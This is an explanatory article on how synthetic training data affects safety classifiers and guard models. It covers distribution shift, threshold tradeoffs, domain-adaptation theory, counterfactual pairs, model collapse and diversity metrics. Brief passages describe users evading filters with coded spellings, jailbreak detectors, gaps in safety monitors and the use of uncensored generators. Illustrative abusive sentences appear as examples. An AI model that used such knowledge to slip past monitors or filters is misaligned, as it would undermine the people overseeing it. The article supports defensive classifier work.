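# Synthetic data and edge-case coverage in the training of safety classifiers

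## What safety classifiers are trained on and what distribution shift means

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a text for harmfulness under a written policy. Social networks run such classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer language models run them on users' prompts and the models' answers, where they are called guard models. Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are texts paired with a verdict. For common kinds of abuse, a company can collect these from its own traffic. For rare harms, it mostly cannot. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that well under one in a thousand prompts at OpenAI involved self-harm. Developers have therefore turned to synthetic data, meaning training examples that a template or a language model (the generator) writes or rewrites.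 Synthetic data is cheap to produce, and developers can request it for any harm they can describe. It is much less clear whether it teaches a classifier about cases missing from real data or mainly about how the generator writes.

### From score to decision

A classifier takes a text, such as a forum post, a prompt, or a prompt with its answer, and outputs one or more numbers. Markov and colleagues' moderation model outputs eight numbers, five for broad kinds of harm and three for severe subcategories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model that instead generates a label combining a verdict with a policy category. The model's confidence comes from the probability of generating that label.

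The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores at or above it. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged texts, so recall and FPR rise together, and raising it lowers both. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this tradeoff when Meta decided to require higher confidence from its filters before they remove a post. In the announcement, which Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* reproduces, he conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

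A classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are each easy to improve at the other's expense, so either rate alone means little. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, all four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose mean false-positive rate was 0.329. But two of the four missed a large share of the harmful items, 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma.

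Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate (FPR) blocks many innocent people. Operators therefore tend to set a low FPR first and accept whatever recall remains. This works only if the classifier's scores are spread between zero and one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Because so few scores fell in between, a threshold that held the FPR to 1% kept only about a tenth of the guard's recall.

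Recall is also the harder rate to measure, because the missed texts are mixed in with everything else the classifier let through. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) of 0.837 on 1,000 posts that the social network's moderation service had labelled. On 1,000 random posts from the whole 2025 stream, recall was 0.222, which a review of flagged posts alone would not have revealed. The recall estimate is rough because it depends only on the harmful posts among those 1,000.

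### Changes in inputs, in frequency and in policy

All these rates depend on the collection of texts used to measure them. The collection that matters is the deployment distribution, meaning the texts a classifier receives in use, at their real frequencies. Distribution shift is any difference between the deployment distribution and the training data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard names for types of shift, following a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Let *x* be a text and *y* its correct label. In covariate shift, the mix of texts, P(*x*), changes but P(*y*|*x*) does not. In prior probability shift, the frequency of harmful texts, P(*y*), changes but P(*x*|*y*) does not. In concept shift, the relationship between *x* and *y* changes, so the same text may deserve a different label.

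Covariate shift, or input shift, occurs when users trying to get past a filter adopt new spellings and coded phrases, or turn on a new target. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on later ones. Updating it with recent examples, selected to favour its probable mistakes, raised recall from 0.845 to 0.878. When they trained on one dataset (Jigsaw) and tested on another (DynaHate, which people wrote with a model in the loop to expose hard cases), the same kind of update raised recall from 0.711 to 0.852. This larger gain is harder to interpret because Jigsaw is labelled for toxicity and DynaHate for hate, so the definition changed along with the inputs. Xin and colleagues also warn that overall measures of change in the text can stay modest while abuse of one group grows, because averaging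 dilutes a local change.

Harmless inputs also shift, which changes the FPR even when the threshold stays the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts from one archive of real chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those from another. Curated text is an even worse basis for setting thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts built to bypass a model's safety training) in a language model's internal activations. The thresholds were chosen to give an FPR of 5% using a curated set of harmless instructions, but on real users' prompts the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

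A change in the frequency of harm leaves recall and FPR alone, at least in the pure case, and damages precision. With prevalence π (the share of texts that are harmful), recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

If a self-harm filter has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, 98% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half harmful, but only about 4% are correct on a forum where one post in a thousand is harmful. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect in a detector of economic announcements in futures prices. Its precision averaged 0.955 on two pools of candidates in which most were genuine. On a pool where about a tenth were genuine, it was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the formula relating precision to prevalence. Correcting for this kind of shift requires no new training text. If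 the operator knows the new frequencies, Bayes' theorem converts the old scores into correct ones, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, though finding the frequency of a very rare harm requires a lot of labelling.

Concept shift arises in moderation whenever a policy changes what counts as harmful, so that the same text needs a different label. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dating talk, which may be fine in a product for adults but is not in one for children. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect with 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from the platform Xiaohongshu. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A policy revision then added exemptions that changed the labels of 10,000 otherwise unchanged posts. A fine-tuned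 model's precision, averaged over the four levels, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

A classifier that perfectly reproduced the old policy would be wrong about all 10,000 relabelled posts, a fifth of the set, under the new one. Training it on another million examples with old labels would not correct those errors, because it needs new labels. The system that Lu and colleagues propose classifies a post by a vote among similar past cases. When they revised the labels of the stored cases, its average precision and recall fell by less than two points, though the comparison is the developers' own, on posts from their own platform. Another remedy is to give the classifier the current policy along with the content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that this works only partly for images, because models that often recognise risky content do not consistently change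 their decision when a different policy applies to the same image.

### Rare cases and boundary cases

People who build classifiers often use "edge case" to mean either a rare case, which is a kind of input that seldom occurs in the collected data, or a boundary case, which lies close to the policy's line between harmful and harmless. Rare cases can be scarce even in a dataset built on purpose. Of the 2,872 examples in the evaluation set that Nandwana and colleagues built for the game platform Roblox, 14 concern child exploitation, two concern paid random items and one concerns intellectual property. Such cases are not necessarily hard to judge. Boundary cases, however, can be common. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists figurative violence ("kill it in the market") and a fire investigator's question about accelerants and pour patterns, terms an arsonist might also use. Some inputs are both rare and on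 the boundary, such as the investigator's question in Amharic.

Boundary cases and unusual cases require different searches. To find boundary cases, Markov and colleagues sent human labellers the texts with scores nearest 0.5, where the model was least certain. This search can miss a harmful text unlike anything in the training data, because the model may give it a confidently low score. Their system therefore also selected some texts at random. Synthetic data offers a third method, since a developer can write an unusual case without waiting for it to turn up, provided that somebody has thought of it.

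Coverage and diversity are also distinct properties. Coverage is how much of a stated target, either a distribution or a list of kinds, the data represents. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, whatever the target. One of OpenAI's templates for synthetic self-harm text prompted GPT-3 to write a post about cutting, with slots for the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear ("camera" in the printed example). Ten thousand outputs could differ a good deal in wording and circumstance without any mentioning an overdose or an eating disorder, so the set would be diverse but miss most of its target. Conversely, a file with two near-identical examples for every harm on the list covers the list but has almost no diversity. Quantifying either property requires formal measures, which depend heavily on how one describes the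 target.

### How developers make synthetic data, and where blind spots enter

The work begins with a written policy or a list of harms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. *HaloGuard 1.0* started from 46 policy files, 17 of them for plainly harmless topics, and split them into 2,940 subcategories, on the reasoning that a generator given broad instructions repeats a few typical examples. A long list helps with that problem, but in most pipelines a harm missing from the list gets no examples at all. Later counts of coverage use the same list, so they will look complete despite the omission.

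Next the developer prompts a generator with the policy. Many commercial models refuse to write harmful text, so *Poly-Guard* used uncensored ones, and *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse. The helpful-only model invented 10 one-sentence personas and combined them with 200 scenarios, two verdicts (block or allow) and 15 dialogues for each combination. The theoretical maximum is 60,000 dialogues, all based on the same 10 personas. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes synthetic prompts as too grammatical, too explicit and usually longer than requested, so its pipeline has the generator imitate the length and tone of real prompts.

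The next step, sometimes done at the same time, is to vary the attributes of the examples. The template for self-harm posts is an early case, and *HaloGuard 1.0* combines each subcategory with different forms of request, levels of detail and text formats. *BARRED* (2026) has a language model propose the dimensions along which the examples should differ. Any property outside those dimensions varies only by chance. The most useful variation may be one that changes the label. For each harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* adds a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. These counterparts, called hard negatives, keep the classifier from labeling a text harmful just because it contains a word such as "malware".

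Paraphrase and translation produce variants of existing examples. *SingGuard* (2026) re-checks every translated item under the original policy, because translation can weaken a harmful intent or change the correct label. The developers of HaloGuard translated only the harmful examples for an early version, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. Translating the harmless examples as well fixed the imbalance. Translation still cannot supply insults and euphemisms that exist only in the target language.

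Filters then remove refusals, duplicates and broken text. This is largely uncontroversial, but errors still get through. HaloGuard's English keyword filter missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled as harmless. Filters that judge harm are riskier. The pipeline in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which pairs unsafe prompts with safe refusals, keeps only prompts that an existing guard model rates unsafe. A new classifier trained on data filtered that way would get no examples of the harmful prompts that the older guard misses, which are the examples it most needs. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) drops an example when several language models disagree about it or confidently contradict its label. This removes mistakes, but it probably also removes boundary cases, since those are where the models disagree.

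The last step is labelling the text. The simplest method is to label everything the generator wrote in response to a request for harmful text as harmful. Markov and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, adding twice as much synthetic text as they had human-labelled examples, and performance got worse. Most later pipelines use a second model to assign the labels. Nandwana and colleagues compared their labelling models with GPT-4o, which had reached a recall of 90.36% and a false positive rate of 9.34% against human experts. At that recall, about 96 of every 1,000 harmful texts would enter the training data labelled as harmless. Random errors would mostly add noise, but if the errors are concentrated in one kind of harm, such as insults with no rude words in them, the classifier learns to treat that kind as acceptable. A test set labelled by the same model would not reveal the problem, because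 its labels would contain the same errors.

One claim about synthetic data is that generated examples fill regions that collected data leaves nearly empty. A rival claim is that they reproduce the gaps of the generator, and of the list and the labelling model used with it. Markov and colleagues found some support for the first claim. For subcategories with very few real examples, adding generated texts that people had inspected and labelled brought a clear improvement. But they also doubted whether model outputs would be varied enough to match the real world. If the first claim is right, recall should rise on rare harmful texts written by people, without a matching rise in the FPR. If the second is right, scores should improve on generated test sets but much less, or not at all, on human-written ones.

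## Why added synthetic data can widen or narrow a classifier in theory

Generated examples can fill some gaps in a dataset and deepen others, so adding them can both widen and narrow a classifier. Learning theory offers a way to track both effects. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) asked when a classifier trained on texts from one source will also work on a different target. For a safety classifier, the source is the training set, including generated examples, and the target is the deployment distribution.

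### A bound on the error in use

Let h be a classifier that answers "harmful" or "harmless", and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target texts that it gets wrong. Ben-David and colleagues proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

If a developer estimates the divergence d_HΔH from samples, the bound gains one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error ε_S(h) is the easiest of the three terms to reduce. Generated text tends to be explicit and regular, so a classifier can label nearly all of it correctly. The outcome then depends mainly on the other two terms.

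The divergence depends on H, the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce. Take any two classifiers from H and measure how often they disagree on source texts and how often on target texts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. Disagreement matters because training cannot choose between two classifiers that agree on all the training data, and the choice may be important if they disagree often in use. (*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) defines the divergence without the factor of two, which removes the half from the bound.)

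The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in H can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both collections follow the same labelling rule and H contains that rule. If the labels on the generated texts follow a different rule from the policy's, no classifier can match both, and λ grows. Measuring λ requires labelled target texts, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that a developer with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

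To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source texts by at most half the divergence. The source disagreement rate is in turn at most the source error of h plus that of h*. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

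If a share p of the training set is synthetic and the rest is a fair sample of the deployment distribution, the middle term, the divergence of the whole set, is exactly p times the divergence of the synthetic part. A training set that is 90% synthetic therefore takes on 90% of the generator's divergence, but it also gives the developer a larger sample, from which a classifier learns more reliably. Ben-David and colleagues worked out when the larger sample stops making up for the divergence. For a linear classifier with 1,601 adjustable parameters and a total divergence of 0.715, their bound favours ignoring the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, however much source data is available. That figure does not apply to large neural networks, which have far more capacity, but for them too, data from outside the target distribution is most useful when target data is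 scarce.

A developer can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell synthetic texts from real ones. If it mislabels 5% of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Strictly, this estimates a simpler quantity that is never larger than d_HΔH. Ben-David and colleagues tried the method on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target, and found that the kinds of product easiest to tell apart from clothing also gave the least accurate classifiers. But the distances were too large for the bound to guarantee anything. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, which is the error rate of random guessing. The bound is also pessimistic by design, since it covers the worst pair of classifiers in H, including pairs that rely on features a sensible training run would ignore. Lowering the bound is therefore a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't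 guarantee it.

Rare harms pose a further difficulty because ε_T is an average over all traffic. If one post in a thousand is harmful and 2% of the harmful posts are of some rare kind, that kind makes up one post in 50,000, and missing every one of them adds only 0.00002 to the target error. To get any assurance about the rare kind, a developer has to treat it as a separate target. If the training set contains no example of it, and H contains classifiers able to pick it out, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2. The right-hand side of the bound is then at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

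### Importance weighting

For covariate shift, where only the mix of texts differs, statisticians have a standard correction. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training text x by

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are its probabilities in the target and the source. A kind of text that makes up 8% of traffic and 2% of the training data gets a weight of 4. On average, the weighted training loss then equals the loss in use.

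The equality requires p_S(x) to be above zero wherever p_T(x) is. If a kind of harm occurs in traffic but never in the training data, the ratio's denominator is zero, and there is no example to weight. Very small counts cause a milder version of this problem. Four examples with a weight of ten each count as forty, but they contain only four people's wording, and the classifier may learn incidental features of those four posts. Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. Unlike weighting, synthetic data can in principle add examples where there were none, but only if the generator writes them.

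### An example with four kinds of harassment

Suppose a forum's harassment falls into four kinds: open insults (70% of harmful posts), threats (20%), coded slurs (8%) and feigned concern (2%), such as "I do worry that someone as fragile as you won't see the spring". These numbers are invented. The forum has collected 200 harmful posts in those proportions, and a developer wants to generate 1,800 more. If the developer doesn't specify which kinds to write, the generator produces 90% insults, 9% threats, 1% coded slurs and no feigned concern. The developer could instead request 450 posts of each kind.

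| Kind of harassment | Collected posts | With 1,800 posts of the generator's choice | With 450 posts per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 140 (70%) | 1,760 (88.0%) | 590 (29.5%) |
| Threats | 40 (20%) | 202 (10.1%) | 490 (24.5%) |
| Coded slurs | 16 (8%) | 34 (1.7%) | 466 (23.3%) |
| Feigned concern | 4 (2%) | 4 (0.2%) | 454 (22.7%) |

When the generator chooses what to write, the number of coded slurs rises from 16 to 34, but their share of harmful posts falls from 8% to 1.7%. Whether the classifier gets better or worse at coded slurs depends on how flexible it is and how long it trains. A flexible model with room to fit each kind of post separately loses nothing from the extra insults and benefits from the extra slurs. But training minimises an average loss, so a small model, or one whose training stops early, has to trade some examples off against others, and a kind of post with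 a smaller share has less influence on the result. Errors on feigned concern, for example, had 2% of the weight in the loss on harmful posts before augmentation and have 0.2% after it.

Importance weights of about 4.7 on each coded slur and 10 on each of the four posts of feigned concern could restore the old balance. Feigned concern would then influence training as much as before, but the model would have no more evidence about it.

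A balanced set, with 450 posts per kind, is further from real traffic than a set in which the generator chooses the kinds. To match the forum's proportions, 40.5% of the balanced set's harmful posts would have to change kind, compared with 18% of the other set's. The balanced set therefore looks worse when judged by a bound on average error, but it improves recall on the rare kinds. A developer who also wants realistic proportions can weight feigned concern down to 0.09 without trouble, because the set has 454 examples of it. This assumes that the generator can write feigned concern and does not repeat one sentence 450 times with small changes, which diversity scores are meant to detect.

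Now suppose that the trained classifier catches 95% of insults, threats and coded slurs, and no feigned concern at all. Its overall recall is

0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 95% + 0.08 × 95% + 0.02 × 0% = 93.1%.

A classifier with no gap would have 95% recall. On a test set of 500 real harmful posts, chance can move the estimate by about two points in either direction, so 93.1% would not look unusual. About ten of the 500 posts would be feigned concern, and the classifier's failure on all ten would be obvious to anyone who sorted the results by kind. A test set from the same generator would not reveal the gap, because it would contain no feigned concern and measured recall would be 95%.

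### Where new information comes from

A generator fitted only to the 200 collected posts could not give a classifier any information that the posts don't already contain, so any improvement from synthetic data has to come from outside the collected examples. Training on that generator's output would probably make the classifier worse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier result by Awan and Cai that an estimate made from synthetic data, drawn from a model fitted to real data, has twice the variance of an estimate made directly from the real data. The variance doubles because drawing a new sample from the fitted model adds as much noise as the original sample already had.

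The generator's pretraining is the largest outside source. A language model has read far more abuse than a forum's moderators have labelled. How much this is worth depends on how many kinds of text the generator will write, and Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, derived the dependence in a simplified model. They rank kinds of input by frequency, with the i-th most common kind having a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The learner memorises the right answer for every kind it has seen and fails on the rest. The generator produces only the k most common kinds. After training on T generated examples, the learner's error on real inputs is of the order of

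T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

More generated data shrinks the first part and has no effect on the second. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the benefit levels off at around k^β, or 32,000 examples. Before that point, and while real data is scarce, a generated example helps about as much as a real one. The formula therefore allows both a real gain in coverage and a ceiling set by the generator's range. The ceiling may be higher in practice, because the learner is cruder than any actual classifier, which can sometimes recognise an unseen kind of abuse by its similarity to one it has seen.

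A written policy adds kinds of harm that the generator would not have produced unprompted, and it defines the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. In the forum example, the policy lets the developer ask for 450 posts of feigned concern. It contains little about how people phrase such posts, so the generator has to draw on its pretraining or guess.

Human-written seeds can fill part of this gap. The four collected posts of feigned concern can go into the prompt as examples with real phrasing to imitate, though the variations are likely to stay close to them. If there is money to collect more real data, Dohmatob and colleagues show that, for average error, data on the kinds just past the generator's cut-off restores the normal benefit of more data. Data that starts much further out, for instance at twice the cut-off rank, does not help by that measure, because the kinds in between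 are still missing and account for most of the remaining error. An operator with a legal duty to catch one extremely rare harm would reasonably collect examples of that harm instead.

Filtering adds the judgement of the person or system that does it. A filter can't add kinds of post that are missing from the output, but it can greatly change the proportions of those that are there. If 1% of the output consists of coded slurs, a filter that keeps all of those and one in twenty of the other posts raises the slurs' share to about 17%.

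### When the generator's style predicts the label

Generated posts differ from human posts in style as well as in their proportions. When that style appears mostly under one label, the classifier learns to predict the label from the style instead of the content. This happens easily because harmful examples are scarce, so developers generate those first.

Consider a training set made up of the forum's 2,000 harmful posts, 1,800 of them generated, and 2,000 harmless posts written by people. A rule that flags all posts in the generator's style and no others would classify 3,800 of the 4,000 correctly, or 95%. In use, where people write the posts, it would flag nothing, so its recall would be zero. Training would seldom produce a rule based on style alone, but a model can reach low training error by relying heavily on style, which doesn't help it detect harmful posts written by people. This reliance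 can also raise the false positive rate, because many people now have a chatbot polish their harmless messages.

The bound accounts for this case exactly. If H contains both the style rule and a perfect rule based on content, λ is zero. The two rules disagree on 5% of the training posts and on 50% of a test set of human posts, half of which are harmful. Half the divergence is therefore at least 0.45, and adding the source error of 0.05 gives 0.50, the style rule's true error on that test set. All the labels were correct, and each additional harmful post from the generator would have lowered the rule's training error further.

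Generating harmless posts with the same model, prompts and settings breaks the link between style and label, because the style then occurs under both labels. The HaloGuard classifier that flagged Chinese small talk had learned a similar shortcut from translation, and the remedy was the same. But the two sets of posts also have to match in every other feature the generator controls. If the generated harmful posts are short and angry and the harmless ones are long and helpful, the classifier learns length and tone as shortcuts instead.

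### Paired edits

Edited pairs are a more thorough way to break such links. A person or a model changes a text just enough to flip its label, so that "someone should burn down that mosque" becomes "someone should repaint that mosque". Everything outside the edit appears once under each label, so the classifier can no longer use topic, length or style to predict the label.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to show that useful features can disappear in the same way. Each text is a list of numbers, called features. Robust features have the same relation to the label in training and in use, while the relation of spurious features to the label can change. In the training data, both kinds average +μ for one label and −μ for the other, with random noise added, so an ordinary least-squares classifier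 cannot distinguish them and uses both.

An ideal edit moves all the robust features by 2μ, to the average of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined original and edited texts, the spurious features are then uncorrelated with the label, so least squares gives them a weight of zero, as intended. But if there are two groups of robust features and the editors change only one, the other group, like the spurious features, stays the same while the label flips, so it also gets a weight of zero.

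Whether the pairs still help depends on how much of the useful signal the edits change. Joshi and He measured error as the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, on data where the spurious features carry no information. If the useful and spurious signals are equally strong and the edits change a quarter of the useful signal, the error is 0.30 with the pairs and 0.17 without them. According to Joshi and He's proposition, the pairs reduce error only when the edits change more than about 77% of the useful signal, though their equations as printed seem to put the threshold at one half. With either threshold, editors who always make the same kind of change can make a classifier worse than it would have been without their edits.

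Their experiments with a pretrained language model (RoBERTa) supported the same conclusion. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on pairs whose edits only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on new pairs of that type, against 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On pairs whose edits changed a negation, the model trained on insertions reached 55.0%, against 69.3% for the one trained on ordinary examples. With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit. The pairs also introduced a shortcut, because the human editors had often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not". On a stress test where a negation word does not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% with the pairs and 57.5% without them.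 *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found no advantage for such pairs over a similar amount of ordinary data.

In the forum example, the obvious way to make a harmful post harmless is to remove the insult. A classifier trained on many pairs edited this way would rely on insulting words, which posts that feign concern don't contain. The features that do mark those posts as harmful, such as a gently worded hint at the reader's death, would have appeared equally under both labels in any pair where the editor didn't change them. A better set of pairs would flip some labels by changing the target, some by changing the speaker, and some by turning a threat into a report of one.

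### Repeated training on generated text

A separate body of theory concerns generators trained on the output of earlier generators. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages of what they call model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the tails of the original distribution, meaning its improbable events. In the late stage, its output narrows until it barely resembles the original distribution. They attribute the collapse to errors from finite samples, models too limited to represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures.

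Finite sampling alone can remove rare kinds of text from synthetic data. A kind of text with probability q is missing from a random sample of M texts with probability (1 − q)^M. If one harmful post in a thousand is of some kind, a sample of 200 harmful posts has an 82% chance of containing none. A generator that perfectly reproduced the frequencies in such a sample would never produce that kind, and no later generator trained only on its output could bring it back. With repeated sampling, other kinds drop out too, generally the rare ones first, until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model (OPT-125m) on encyclopedia text through several generations, each learning from the previous one's output. Performance fell when they kept none of the original text, but the loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of it.

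Sampling settings cut the tail further. Developers often set a generator to ignore unlikely next words or favour likely ones, because the text reads better. Dohmatob and colleagues show that both settings shorten or thin the tail in a single generation. Over n generations, the floor under the error grows in proportion to n. Any fixed share of real data eventually removes the floor, but slowly. If a tenth of the training data is real, as in the forum example, the error stays level until the set holds about ten times k^β examples, or roughly 316,000 for the values used earlier. After that, the error falls as it would with the real examples alone.

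Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most of the alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that each generation's data replaces the data before it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose with each generation when new text replaced old text, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the original and all earlier text. Error also rose, though more slowly, when fully synthetic datasets grew at the same pace, so dataset size did not explain the difference. Earlier work on linear models had shown that error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data is replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates.

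One of their experiments shows why a limit on average error may do little to protect rare cases. They trained image models on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate. The models kept producing the main types of face, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

A later paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), studied regression on a single mixture of real and synthetic data and concluded that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, partly because the two papers define collapse differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem, collapse means that error grows without limit, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* it is enough that error stops falling as the dataset grows. With plenty of data, the error floor in the latter analysis is about p² times the mismatch between the real and synthetic labelling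 rules, where p is the synthetic share. The floor is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch at 1% synthetic data, which few developers would notice, and 81% of it at the forum's 90%.

The mismatch in that formula is in how real and synthetic data are labelled. Real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution in the main analysis, so the extra term vanishes if both also follow the same labelling rule. For a safety classifier, this makes it important for people to check the labels of generated texts. Dohmatob and colleagues show that reweighting does not generally remove the floor unless the weights push the synthetic share towards zero.

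Other papers agree that training on synthetic data alone causes collapse, but differ on what happens when real data is included. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that collapse always occurs with synthetic data alone, and finds that the amount of synthetic data must be chosen carefully when it is mixed with real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives the same collapse when synthetic data replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that a small proportion of synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse and that a collapsed generator can hardly recover. These claims are difficult to compare without knowing, for each, whether the data accumulates and what counts as collapse.

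### How far one round of augmentation resembles this

A developer who generates 1,800 posts once and trains a classifier on them has taken only the first step of the recursive process. The generator is not trained on the classifier's data, so errors cannot compound. It has usually been trained on far more than the forum's 200 posts, whereas the basic theory assumes it has only that sample to learn from. The developer also normally keeps the real examples, which is the favourable case in nearly all the results. Classification is also easier than generation, because a classifier only has to separate harmful posts from harmless ones, not reproduce how often each kind of post occurs. It can sometimes do this even for a kind of harm that is absent from its training data.

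However, the tail can be lost without recursion. The plateau in *A Tale of Tails* and the floor in *Strong Model Collapse* both appear after one generation. In the forum example, the feigned concern is missing from the first batch. Collapse theory therefore predicts fairly well what goes missing first, but it is a poor guide to how fast a classifier would deteriorate.

The resemblance grows when a team uses each version of a classifier to help build the next, for instance by having it label the next training set. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. In each round, new texts arrive from the real distribution. Each text gets its label from the previous round's classifier with probability α, and otherwise gets the true label. Nobody records which source a label came from. The learner then picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors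 on all the data so far, which is roughly the goal of ordinary training.

When α exceeds one half, this learner's error stops improving on some problems, including one as simple as finding a cut-off point on a line, however many rounds follow. The first classifier's mistakes come back as labels, and the wrong labels outnumber the right ones in the places where it erred. Amin and colleagues also constructed algorithms that learn the true rule for any α below one, though they did not consider how much computation these algorithms need.

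They also examined the problem of estimating an average, which bears on the advice to accumulate data. If only the first round contains real data and every later round is synthetic, the variance of an estimate that pools all rounds equally approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of an estimate from the first round alone. The variance stays finite, so there is no collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, but using only the real data would give a better estimate.

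## How coverage and diversity are measured

In the forum example, the developer knew that harassment came in four kinds and how many posts of each kind the training set held. Nobody has that information for a real dataset. A developer typically has a few thousand generated texts and wants to know whether they repeat one another and how much of the target they miss. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores to measure this. The scores often conflict, mostly because researchers use "coverage" and "diversity" to mean different things.

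### Repetition in wording

The cheapest measures count repeated strings. Distinct-n is the simplest:

distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (number of all n-word sequences).

The posts "you people are vermin" and "you people are parasites" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.63. Four of their six two-word sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Both scores fall as a dataset grows, because new sentences mostly reuse words that have already appeared. The forum's augmented set of 2,000 harmful posts would therefore look more repetitive than the 200 collected ones, almost regardless of its content. A fair comparison uses random samples of equal size from each set.

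Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU takes the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in some reference texts, and combines them in a geometric mean with a penalty for short texts. Self-BLEU treats every text in turn as the candidate and all the others as references:

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all texts except xᵢ).

A high value means that the texts share a lot of phrasing. A larger dataset can also raise the value, because more references give more chances of a match.

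The compression ratio is a file's original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression programs store a repeated passage only once, so repetitive data has a high ratio. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that both this ratio and n-gram scores like distinct-n vary with the length of the texts. They cut every text to the median length before computing the compression ratio, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

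A lexical score's result also depends on whether it measures variety within each text or across the set. Deshpande and colleagues generated unsafe answers by adding a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations, which pushes its output towards a concept such as toxicity. For two of their four concepts, a stronger push barely changed the variety of vocabulary within each answer. Across the set, however, diversity by compression ratio fell as the push grew in seven of eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93. A reviewer who read a handful of those answers could easily have found each one varied enough and missed how similar they were to one another.

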